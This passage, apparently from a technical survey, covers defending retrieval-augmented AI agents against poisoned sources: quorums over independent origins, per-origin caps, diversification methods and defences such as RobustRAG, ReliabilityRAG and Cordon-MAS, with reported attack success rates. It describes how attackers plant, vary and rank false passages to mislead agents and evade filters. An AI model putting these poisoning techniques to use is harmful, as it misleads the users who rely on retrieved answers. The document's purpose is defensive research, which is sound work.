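Suppose five sources estimate how many days a bridge will be closed. The honest estimates are between 10 and 14 days, and every hostile source says 100. The trimmed mean and Krum both assume one hostile source:

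| Rule | One hostile: 10, 11, 12, 14, 100 | Two hostile: 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | Three hostile: 10, 11, 100, 100, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 29.4 | 46.6 | 64.2 |
| Median | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 41 | 70.3 |
| Krum | 11 | 11 | 100 |

The trimmed mean fails when there are more hostile sources than it removes from each end. Krum still works with two hostile sources here, but only because the honest estimates are close together. Its usual guarantee requires N ≥ 2f + 3, which means five sources if one is hostile, seven if two are and nine if three are. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four sources, the median and a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end are the same calculation.

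Hostile sources can still shift the result by giving plausible numbers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) measures the squared distance between a rule's result and the average of the honest values, divided by the variance of those values. It shows that with f hostile sources among N, the worst case for any rule is at least f/(N − 2f). With two hostile sources among five, this bound is 2, an error of about 1.4 standard deviations of the honest values. With two among nine, it is 0.4, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Having more than the minimum of 2f + 1 origins is therefore worthwhile for numerical questions.

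These formulas can also penalise honest sources that are unusual. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested them on medical data divided among four or six hospitals or regions, using federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending changes to the model instead of patient records. On breast cancer data with no attacker, Krum often picked the contribution of the smallest region, which had 40 training patients. The model scored 69, compared with 82 for a plain average; guessing would score 50.

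Weights can undo the protection. In Malkani's skin-image data, one of six centres held 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by the number of images copied that centre's contribution. When that centre turned hostile, accuracy fell to about 12%, no better than guessing. An agent that weights each origin by how many passages it supplies could fail in the same way. Malkani advises choosing which contributions to keep by counting participants, and applying weights only afterwards.

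Averaging sources in small groups before voting also weakens the protection, because one hostile source can corrupt its group's average. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), grouping contributions in pairs can lower the share of hostile contributions a rule can withstand from a half to a quarter. A similar problem could arise if an agent summarises documents in pairs and then takes a vote among the summaries.

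Malkani's method of testing would also be useful for agents. When the largest skin-image centre turned hostile, the accuracy of several unweighted robust rules fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Removing the centre without any attack lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, so most of the damage came from losing its honest data. A designer who tests a rule by corrupting an important source should therefore also run the test with that source missing, because otherwise a rule that works may look broken.

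### When an attacker can add participants

These limits all assume that an attacker cannot increase f at will. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests what happens when this assumption fails. It divides the records of one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which train a model to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. An attacker adds fake hospitals from the tenth round of training.

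In one version, the fakes trained on realistic records with the outcomes reversed. The scores below give the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Defence | 5 fakes (33% of participants) | 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, no defence | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
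| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate, then weighted average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum worked while the fakes were a minority and failed once they made up half the participants. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose contributions are too alike, kept working because the fakes were all learning the same reversed lesson. But when the attacker sent random contributions and varied each one, the fakes' contributions were less alike than those of the real hospitals. FoolsGold then gave the fakes all of the weight, and with only five fakes the score fell to 0.46. An attacker can evade copy detection in the same way by rewriting each report.

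The identity gate admitted only hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority, so it kept out every fake hospital, however many there were. This result follows directly from the design, as Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the authority not giving credentials to fake hospitals.

The gate did not protect against real hospitals that turned hostile. When the two largest hospitals reversed their data, the gate scored 0.41 with a weighted average after it and 0.89 with the median after it. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using the gate and the median together. For an agent, the closest equivalent is a quorum among sources that someone approved in advance.

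### Picking the numbers

The table below lists suggested quorums by how serious an error would be and how many independent origins answer the question. These are starting points that a designer should adjust after testing.

| Origins that answer | Easy to reverse, such as a restaurant tip | Costly, such as a lorry's route | Irreversible, such as a large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, naming the source | Abstain | Abstain without a trusted anchor |
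| 2 | 1, if the other does not disagree | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

With four or six origins, the designer can use the row for the next larger number. The middle column uses the smallest majority, which best protects against blocked answers. The right-hand column gives fewer false answers but more refusals. If the agent reads passages without a separate count, a cap of one per origin is the safest default.

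The designer should set f and the minimum quorum for each kind of decision before the agent starts searching. The agent can raise the quorum when more origins answer, but it should not accept a weaker standard because it failed to find enough support. Otherwise, an attacker could lower the standard by keeping honest sources out of the search results.

If the quorum is too high for the subject, the agent will constantly abstain. Only about 15% of the sanctioned entities had three or more authorities supporting them, so an agent with a quorum of three would abstain on most of those cases. Each time it abstains, the agent should log how many origins answered and whether they disagreed. If few answered, the designer can widen the search, lower the quorum or add a trusted anchor. If enough answered but disagreed, lowering the quorum could let a false claim through, so a person should first investigate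 why they disagreed.

A quorum filled by related sources is harder to notice because the agent rarely abstains and its sources almost always agree, so it seems to work well. To check for this, the designer can remove one owner or news agency at a time from the logs and count how many accepted claims would lose their quorum. If a large share would lose it when a single agency is removed, the agent was mostly counting that agency's clients. A person should also trace a sample of accepted claims back to their origins, since the logs only show connections that someone has recorded.

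## Retrieving from enough different sources

A quorum of three sources cannot form if the search returns pages from only one site. Retrieval systems usually score each passage separately for how well it matches the question, so a site that covers a subject thoroughly can supply every passage the agent reads. Search engineers have long had methods for varying results, mainly because people do not want to read the same thing twice. These methods can help fill a quorum, but some discard evidence that the quorum needs.

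### Choosing passages that differ

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). The system selects passages one at a time. Each candidate d gets credit for matching the question q and a penalty for resembling any passage s already on the list:

score(d) = λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × (highest Sim(d, s) among the selected passages)

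Sim measures similarity, such as the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives an ordinary relevance ranking, and setting it to 0 ranks passages only by how much they differ from the earlier ones.

Suppose the haulage firm's agent wants to know whether Tarn Bridge will be open to lorries on Monday, and the system has already selected a *Valley Herald* story. Three candidates remain:

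| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the *Herald* story | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second *Herald* story | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Highways authority notice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| History of the bridge | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

At λ = 0.7, the authority's notice ranks above the second *Herald* story, as the designer wants. At λ = 0.5, the history page ranks above both, largely because it is unrelated to Monday.

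This happens with real collections too. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that required two encyclopedia articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours and one on George V. An ordinary ranking found the first article and filled the other four slots with honours lists from other years. MMR at λ = 0.5 replaced those lists with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a marquess, but it also missed the article on George V.

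Aspect-based diversification is less prone to wander off like this. The system splits the question into aspects and favours passages that cover aspects the earlier ones left out. The best-known version, xQuAD, comes from Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*:

score(d) = (1 − λ) × P(d | q) + λ × Σ P(a | q) × P(d | a) × Π (1 − P(s | a))

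Here P(d | q) is the passage's relevance to the whole question, P(a | q) is the importance of aspect a, and P(d | a) is how well the passage covers that aspect. The sum runs over the aspects, and the product over the passages already selected gives the chance that none of them covers the aspect.

Suppose the bridge question has two equally important aspects, Monday's closure and the weight limit, and the first passage covers the closure with probability 0.9. A second passage that also covers the closure with probability 0.9 adds only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 to the sum. A passage that instead covers the weight limit with probability 0.8 adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

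A language model can now write the aspects. In *Covering the Unseen* (2026), a small model writes 20 sub-questions and the system keeps the ten that differ most. It then gives less weight to any sub-question whose search results overlap little with the original question's, since it has probably drifted off the subject.

### Different content, same origin

MMR and xQuAD both make a quorum harder to meet when the agent needs to confirm one fact. Suppose the highways authority and an independent reporter both write that the bridge will be open on Monday. MMR penalises the second report for being similar to the first, and xQuAD gives it almost no credit because it covers the same aspect, even though the agent needs that report to meet a quorum of two.

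Conversely, one origin can produce varied content. A single attacker could publish a news story, a driver's complaint and a page of questions and answers, all claiming that the bridge is closed. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) studies attacks that vary planted passages in this way. A method that rewards variety might rank such a set above honest reports that agree with one another.

The designer therefore needs a separate rule for origins. Diversifying content still helps cover all the parts of a broad question, but it cannot show that anyone has confirmed the answer.

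### Selecting under a cap

A per-origin cap is easy to add to an ordinary ranking. For ten slots and a cap of two, the software can work as follows:

1. Retrieve many more candidates than there are slots, perhaps 100, and sort them by relevance.
2. Assign each candidate an origin and set a counter for every origin to zero.
3. Look at the highest-ranked remaining candidate. If its origin's counter has reached two, skip it. Otherwise, select it and add one to the counter.
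4. Repeat until the ten slots are full or the candidates run out.
5. Count the distinct origins among the selected passages and compare the total with the quorum.

This method is greedy, meaning it takes the best available option at each step without planning ahead. Even so, no other selection within the cap has a higher total relevance, because the software skips a passage only when its origin has already supplied two better ones.

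That is no longer true if a passage can have several origins, as with the dependency sets described earlier. Suppose the cap is one passage per origin, and a joint article by the council and the *Herald* has a relevance of 0.9. Selecting it reaches the cap for both origins, which rules out two separate articles, one from each, with a relevance of 0.8 apiece. Those two would have been better, with a total relevance of 1.6.

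The software has to apply the cap before it cuts the list to ten. If it cuts first, the cap can only delete passages, not bring in a new origin. The counters should also cover the whole task rather than one search. With a fresh limit of two for each search, an agent that runs 30 searches could still read 60 pages from one site.

### Limits in web search

Google has both loosened and tightened its limit on how many results can come from one site. Keshava (2010), in *Showing more results from a domain*, illustrated the loosening with a search for exhibitions at the American Museum of Natural History. Before the change, the search would have returned only two results from the museum's site. Afterward it returned seven, followed by a few from other sites, because someone searching for the museum's exhibitions probably wants the museum's website.

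The 2019 change brought back a general limit of two listings per site, with the exception mentioned earlier for especially relevant sites. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, subdomains normally count as part of the main site, but Google may treat them as separate sites when that seems relevant. Search Engine Land reported that the limit applies only to the main listings, not to separate features such as top stories, video snippets and image carousels.

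The change made little difference overall. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019), the search-marketing company Moz checked the results for 10,000 search terms and found that average site diversity rose from 90.23% to 90.72%. On this scale, 80% means eight different sites among ten results, so most pages were already varied. It would also be unwise to treat Google's limit as the agent's cap, because Google makes exceptions based on its own judgement of relevance, which an agent's designer cannot inspect or adjust.

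### How concentrated AI citations are

AI search systems draw on many sites but use a few of them often. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations from conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% of them went to news sites, and every provider's models gave a disproportionate share of those citations to a small number of outlets. The most-cited outlet was Reuters for OpenAI's models, Indiatimes for Google's and the BBC for Perplexity's.

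Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains received only one. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every domain receives equally many citations and close to 1 if a few receive nearly all. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which covers consumer markets such as electronics and telecommunications, and *Ask Again* (2026), which covers requests for lists, use the same measure:

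| Study | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.671 |
| *Ask Again* | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.583 |

Perplexity has the lowest score in each study, but the order of ChatGPT and Gemini changes. The scores depend on the questions and on how many citations each study collected, so they are a poor basis for setting a cap. A more useful basis would be the share of passages that the designer's own agent gets from its largest origin.

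Source concentration also occurs in traditional search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines spread their citations slightly more evenly over domains than traditional search engines did. But citation counts can understate a site's influence. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared answers with the sources they cited and found that Wikipedia's share of Perplexity's answers was 9.6 percentage points larger than its share of the sources would suggest.

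A cap takes slots from heavily used sites and gives them to little-used ones, so its effect depends on the quality of both. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, government websites received a third of the citations that went to the top 25 domains, and Wikipedia another 15%. A detection tool classified about 16% of all the pages it could read as AI-generated, and 97.1% of those pages were outside the top 25 domains. If the readable pages were distributed across domains in the same way as the citations, the tool flagged about 2% of pages from the top 25 and about 20% of the rest. AI-generated pages are not necessarily false, but this suggests that the sites that gain slots under a cap are often worse than the ones that lose them.

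### Effects on answers

Experiments on diversified retrieval seem to contradict one another until one looks at what the extra variety replaced. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave small models 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the models had to rely on the documents. These are the shares of correct answers:

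| Documents | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different genres | 87.8% | 80.1% |

The copies and paraphrases added nothing, while documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, helped a lot. The benefit remained when Ross and colleagues used only documents that didn't contain the answer's wording. On those 252 questions, Llama's score rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with documents in five genres. But the researchers had checked beforehand that every document supported the right answer. The documents also came from one synthetic dataset, so the test measures variety of form, not independence of origin.

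Real retrieval offers no such guarantee. Brouillette and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model answer questions that each required two articles, and measured how often its answer exactly matched the reference. They then repeated the test after filling the candidate lists with near-copies, half of them copies of the articles that the question needed:

| Selection | Few duplicates | Many near-copies |
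|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR at λ = 0.7 | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| MMR only when needed | 50.8% | 47.8% |

MMR helped when there were many near-copies, because it removed passages that were wasting slots. With few duplicates, it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones, and at λ = 0.3 the score fell to 36.4%. In the main retrieval test, MMR overtook the ordinary ranking once only somewhere between one and three in every thousand pairs of candidates were near-duplicates. The effect was smaller when the duplication came from cutting documents into overlapping pieces, as many working systems do.

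The rule in the last row estimates how many distinct documents the top five amount to, from one if they are all alike to five if they are unrelated. The system switches to MMR only when this estimate is below the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. It switched for under 1% of questions with few duplicates and for 93% of those with many.

This looks like a sensible default for ordinary question answering, but it cannot enforce a source diversity requirement. A quorum requires several origins even for a single fact, and a question that needs only one piece of evidence never triggers this method. The estimate also compares content, so it would count two independent but similarly worded confirmations as little more than one document.

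### Effects on poisoning

Few experiments directly test per-origin caps against poisoning, and the closest ones each test something slightly different. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites where anyone can post, in effect setting a cap of zero for those sites. This rules out an attack through them. Their Co-STORM agent did not search again to replace the lost pages, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automatic score for report quality fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that the block also removes genuine community expertise.

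*ShieldRAG* (2026) tests a system that searches for documents to draft possible answers, then searches again for evidence to check them, without reusing documents from the first search. With five poisoned documents in the collection, the attack succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 19% when reuse was allowed. Even with the rule against reuse, the attack on the second search succeeded in 58% of cases, presumably because one attacker can supply different documents for both searches. A rule that excluded whole origins might do better, unless the attacker used several websites.

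Other researchers varied the search method instead. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combining keyword search with embedding search cut one attack's success rate from 38% to 0% in 50 trials, but an attack designed for both methods still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested a similar defence on systems that retrieve images as well as text. Merging the results of two retrieval methods cut one attack's success rate from 95% to 65%, but it also cut accuracy without any attack from 95% to 60%.

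### When a cap lets an attacker in

Take the museum search again, with seven of the first ten results from the museum and three from other honest sites. An attacker who sells fake tickets has two pages just below the top ten. Without a cap, the agent never sees them. A cap of two removes five of the museum's pages, and the next five candidates move up, including both of the attacker's:

| Slots held by | No cap | Cap of two, slots refilled | Cap of two, slots left empty |
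|---|---|---|---|
| The museum | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Three other sites from the top ten | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest sites from lower down | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The attacker | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker's share of passages | 0% | 20% | 0% |

No origin holds more than 20% of the slots, as the cap requires. But the attacker has gone from no passages to the maximum allowed, the same number as the museum. If the attacker had pages on five different websites in those five positions, and the agent counted each website as a separate origin, the attacker's pages would make up half of what the agent reads.

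The same cap would help greatly if the attacker ran the site with seven results. The attacker's share would fall from 70% to 20%, provided that honest pages filled the gap. The cap therefore lowers the attacker's share by 50 percentage points in this situation and raises it by 20 in the other. It lowers the attacker's average share only if hostile sites dominate the results more than two-fifths as often as attackers rank just below a dominant honest site. A designer may still want the cap when hostile sites dominate less often than that, since an attacker who supplies 70% of the passages is far more dangerous than one who supplies 20%. For a search that names a well-known institution, though, the attacker seems much more likely to rank just below an honest site than to run the dominant one.

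### Filling the slots safely

One remedy is a relevance floor, a minimum score below which the software selects nothing. Carbonell and Goldstein already built one into MMR. A floor keeps out filler such as the history of the bridge, but it is much weaker against an attacker, who will write pages that closely match the question. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), poisoned passages reached the top ten 84.6% of the time, and re-scoring the candidates with a slower but more exact relevance model lowered that rate to 73.2%. Adding keyword search lowered it only to 67.3%.

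Going further down the same list of results can help when the cap leaves slots unfilled or when there are too few origins to meet the quorum. It does not help in the museum example, because the software fills the slots from the top down and would select the attacker's two pages however long the list was. A longer list would help there only if another check rejected suspect pages before the software filled the slots. RAGuard, a defence described in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), retrieves more documents than it needs and then filters them.

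New queries can find documents that looking further down the original results would miss. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes a tool that looks for gaps in what a system has retrieved and searches again to fill them. On a collection of research papers about COVID-19, 21.2% of the relevant documents the tool found were not in the top 500 results of any of the three standard search methods used for comparison.

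Rewording the question is often not enough, since Zhang and colleagues' agents kept returning to the same pages after many differently worded searches. The new query should exclude sites that have reached the cap and target a kind of source that is missing, such as the council's closure orders. It should also be neutral, because a search for "why is Tarn Bridge closed" will favour pages that describe the bridge as closed.

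The remaining option is to leave slots empty. In the museum example, this keeps the attacker out and still gives the agent five passages from at least two origins, or from four origins if the three other sites are independent. The agent loses some of the museum's detail, but it doesn't need ten passages to meet a quorum of three.

These remedies work best in a fixed order. The software applies the floor and the cap, then counts the origins that answer the question. If they meet the quorum, it stops and leaves the remaining slots empty. If not, it searches again with new queries, up to a limit the designer sets in advance, because every extra search is another chance to pick up a planted page. If it reaches the limit without a quorum, the agent abstains.

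To check whether this works, the designer of the exposure test should plant false reports both at the top of the results and just below the cut-off, behind an honest site that holds most of the slots, then compare the answers with and without the cap. Planting them only at the top would make the cap look good, since a cap is best at removing false reports there.

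## Reading sources separately and combining the answers

Most systems put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where the wording of any passage can affect how the model treats the others. A cap on text from one origin therefore limits how much text an attacker can supply, but not how much influence that text has.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested how often a single false passage changes a model's answer. The test used GPT-5-mini and 921 questions for which the top ten search results included a passage with the right answer. Korn planted one false document per question and looked at the questions that the system had answered correctly without it. When a plainly worded false passage reached the model, the model gave the attacker's answer 49% of the time. A version that dismissed the other sources as outdated succeeded 82% of the time. In both cases the false passage was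 only one of ten, so a cap of one passage per origin would not have excluded it.

Telling the model to look for contradictions helps only a little. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction lowered one attack's success rate from 34% to 24%. When the attack still succeeded, the model's reasoning mentioned the contradiction, but its answer endorsed the false claim anyway. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes the same behaviour with outdated documents. It also found that explicitly instructing models to follow the retrieved evidence raised the share of correct answers that outdated text overturned, from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 66% for a Llama model.

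Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a language model computes each word of its answer from all the text before it, so it cannot inspect a suspicious passage without including it in the calculation. They conclude that no instruction can guarantee that the passage has no influence. The argument is informal and doesn't show that the influence must be large, but it means that a designer who wants a guarantee has to have the model read the passages separately.

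### Separate answers, then a count

The starting point for this approach is RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Split the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. Put the question to the model once per group, with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Combine the answers by a method that limits how much each one can contribute.

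A planted passage can still mislead the model in the call that includes it, but it cannot make the model ignore the other passages, because the model reads those in separate calls.

For multiple-choice questions, the third step is a majority vote. Free text is harder, because a program that compares strings would count "18 tonnes" and "the limit is 18 tonnes" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps those whose count reaches a threshold:

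threshold = the smaller of α × n and β

Here n is the number of groups that gave an answer. Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short answers. The model then gets the question again, with the retained keywords in alphabetical order and without the original passages.

Suppose the haulage firm's agent needs the weight limit on Tarn Bridge and retrieves ten passages. Seven lead to the answer "18 tonnes", an outdated page leads to "7.5 tonnes", a planted page leads to "40 tonnes", and one has no answer. With nine answers the threshold is 1.8, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. Only "18 tonnes" is kept. Repeating "40 tonnes" fifty times on the planted page wouldn't help the attacker, because each answer counts once. The attacker would do better to write "7.5 tonnes", because the outdated figure would then appear in two answers and the model would have to choose between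 it and the right one.

The threshold can also be too low. If only five groups give an answer, it falls to one, and a planted answer survives without support from any other group. A designer who expects f hostile origins should therefore never let the threshold fall below f + 1, and should have the agent abstain if no answer reaches that number.

The second method combines the answers while the model is writing them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities across the groups, picks the token with the highest total, and continues every answer from there. Suppose there are five groups and the number of tonnes comes next. The four groups without the planted passage give "18" a total of 3.2 and "7.5" a total of 0.5. The group with the planted passage can add at most 1 to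 any token, so "18" still has the higher total, by at least 3.2 to 1.5.

For long answers, RobustRAG can also require the top token to lead the next one by a minimum margin. If the lead is too small, the system uses the token the model would have written without any documents. This method keeps more detail than the keyword method, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

### The argument behind the certificate

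For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer will stay right whatever an attacker writes in a given number of passages. They call this certified robustness. The argument is simplest for a majority vote, if we assume for now that every passage has a different origin.

Suppose the question is whether Tarn Bridge is open, and the ten highest-ranked honest passages give these answers, in order: open, open, closed, open, open, open, no answer, open, closed, open. An attacker who plants f passages pushes the f lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, but cannot change the answers from those that remain. The certificate holds if "open" leads "closed" by more than f votes among the remaining passages, because the attacker can add only f votes.

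| Planted passages (f) | Honest votes for "open" | Honest votes for "closed" | Lead | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | No |

With four planted passages, the attacker can force a tie at five votes each.

The certification procedure for keywords sorts them by whether the attacker can affect their survival. In the weight-limit example, "18 tonnes" always survives and "40 tonnes" never does, so the attacker can decide only whether "7.5 tonnes" survives. The answer is certified if the model gets it right both with and without "7.5 tonnes" in the set of surviving keywords. With more borderline keywords, the procedure tries every combination, and if there are too many to check, it stops without certifying the answer.

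This calculation needs clean passages and the right answer, so it can evaluate a design only on test questions. On a live question, the agent can apply a simpler check to the votes it receives. If the leading answer is ahead by more than f votes, it would still lead without the f votes an attacker may have cast.

### What RobustRAG achieved

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG with keyword counting answered 71% of 100 questions correctly when there was no attack. An ordinary system with the same model, Mistral-7B, answered 69% correctly. With one corrupt passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify that RobustRAG would still answer 38% correctly. They had no proof for the other 33%, but an attacker would not necessarily succeed on those questions. Under the two attacks they tried, accuracy was still 72%. In the worst cases without a defence, attacks succeeded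 over 90% of the time, and RobustRAG cut this to about 10%.

The certified share was much higher for multiple-choice questions, at 71%, because votes can be counted directly without matching different wordings of the same answer. It necessarily fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt.

Other teams have found smaller benefits. *SilentRetrieval* tested a version with one passage per call and a majority vote, which cut attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. In tests by Yu and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the average success rate of a more sophisticated attack from 27.5% to 14.3%, but only from 62% to 44% on scientific claims. A likely reason is that most retrieved passages do not answer the question. If nine genuine passages produce eight "I don't know"s and one right answer, a single planted passage is enough to tie the vote.

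### Giving each origin one answer

RobustRAG's guarantee covers a limited number of corrupt passages, so a single source can exceed that limit with copies. In the original Tarn Bridge example, reading all ten passages separately would give three votes for "open" and seven for "closed", all seven from the *Valley Herald*'s owner. A guarantee against one corrupt passage, or even three, would not protect against this owner.

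RobustRAG groups passages with neighbouring ranks, which can scatter one origin's material over many groups. Putting all passages from one origin into the same group fixes this. The owner of the *Herald* then gets one answer, and "open" wins by three to one. An attacker with f origins can corrupt at most f answers, however many pages those origins publish. The voting argument works as before, with origins in place of passages, and the condition N > 2f from the discussion of quorums applies to the origins that answer.

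Larger groups usually weaken RobustRAG, because a corrupt passage spoils everything in its group. Xiang and colleagues found that groups of three eliminated a seven-point accuracy loss in one version but lowered the certified share. Grouping by origin largely avoids that trade-off, because the model can read several pages from an honest newspaper together without a planted page from elsewhere getting into the group.

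Some reports have more than one dependency, such as a national sanctions list copied from the UN's. The simplest safe way to handle them is to merge all reports that share any dependency, directly or through a chain of other reports, so that no control domain can affect two groups. But this can give the agent fewer votes than the evidence justifies, as in the earlier case of three newspapers that investigated in pairs.

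### Looking for the largest group that agrees

Keywords lose a lot of information in long answers. A model that graded biographies gave RobustRAG's keyword version 65 out of 100, against 78 for an ordinary system. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to keep the detail by using the separate answers only to choose documents. Their system gets one answer per document, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, choosing higher-ranked documents to break ties. The main model then reads the chosen documents together.

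These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a planted instruction:

| System | News questions: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

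ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as it would have without the defense when there was no attack, and it was at least as robust as RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of choosing any corrupt document approaches zero as the number of documents grows. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's certificate, which holds for a particular question and any text the attacker might write.

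Reading the chosen documents together also brings back the original problem, because a planted document that gives the right answer when the model reads it alone would pass the check and could then influence the model in the last step. The proof assumes that malicious answers will usually contradict honest ones, which is reasonable if the attacker wants a different answer to the same question, but less so for a long report, where the attacker may only want to add a product recommendation. The method also counts documents, so seven "closed" passages about Tarn Bridge would form the largest consistent set, which means this method too needs to group documents by origin.

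### Filtering without separate answers

Some designs avoid repeated calls to the main model by comparing embeddings. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes eight retrieved texts and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It looks for the set closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that set's three embeddings instead of the texts. A response took about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

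The summary of the PRA-RAG paper reports an attack success rate of 1% and 71% accuracy on questions from the MS MARCO dataset. In the paper's detailed comparison, PRA-RAG with Vicuna-7B had an attack success rate of 1% and 68% accuracy, against 7% and 40% for RobustRAG. On questions that need several documents, however, PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B answered only 37% correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

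The guarantee behind these figures is much weaker than it sounds. It requires most of the 56 sets to be clean. One poisoned text leaves 35 clean sets, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers just one poisoned text among the eight, whereas a vote among eight origins can withstand three. It also limits only how far an attacker can move the averaged embedding and does not ensure that the answer is right. For Vicuna-7B on MS MARCO, the average limit was 1.91 radians, or about 109 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the proof does not rule out an attacker replacing the meaning almost entirely. The low attack rates come from the experiments, and a designer should not treat them as certified.

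Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, have a separate model read each document alongside the question, record how the model's internal state changes, and drop the documents whose effect differs most from the rest. Their proof assumes that fewer than half the documents are poisoned and that false documents leave a distinctive trace. They acknowledge that the second assumption will not always hold. An honest document that contradicts an outdated majority could also look like an outlier.

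### Keeping raw text away from the writer

Cordon-MAS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, divides the work among four agents. The first reads the raw documents and reduces them to short claims, each with its source. The second compares the claims, and the third decides whether the approved ones can answer the question. The fourth writes the answer from those claims alone, so it doesn't see the documents' persuasive wording.

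The second agent gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and support is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. The agent multiplies influence by one minus support and rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and support of 0.1 scores 0.81 and fails. If the attacker plants more documents and raises the support to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes. An honest claim that appears in only one document fails if its influence is above 0.65.

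Across five sets of questions, Cordon-MAS cut the attack's average success rate to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. But on scientific claims, the rate was 2% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that backed one another up, 70.3% of the false claims passed the second agent's check. Support depends on how many documents back a claim, not how many origins they come from, so one attacker can supply it. Grouping the claims by origin before calculating support would help against a single attacker with many pages, but not against separate parties who collude.

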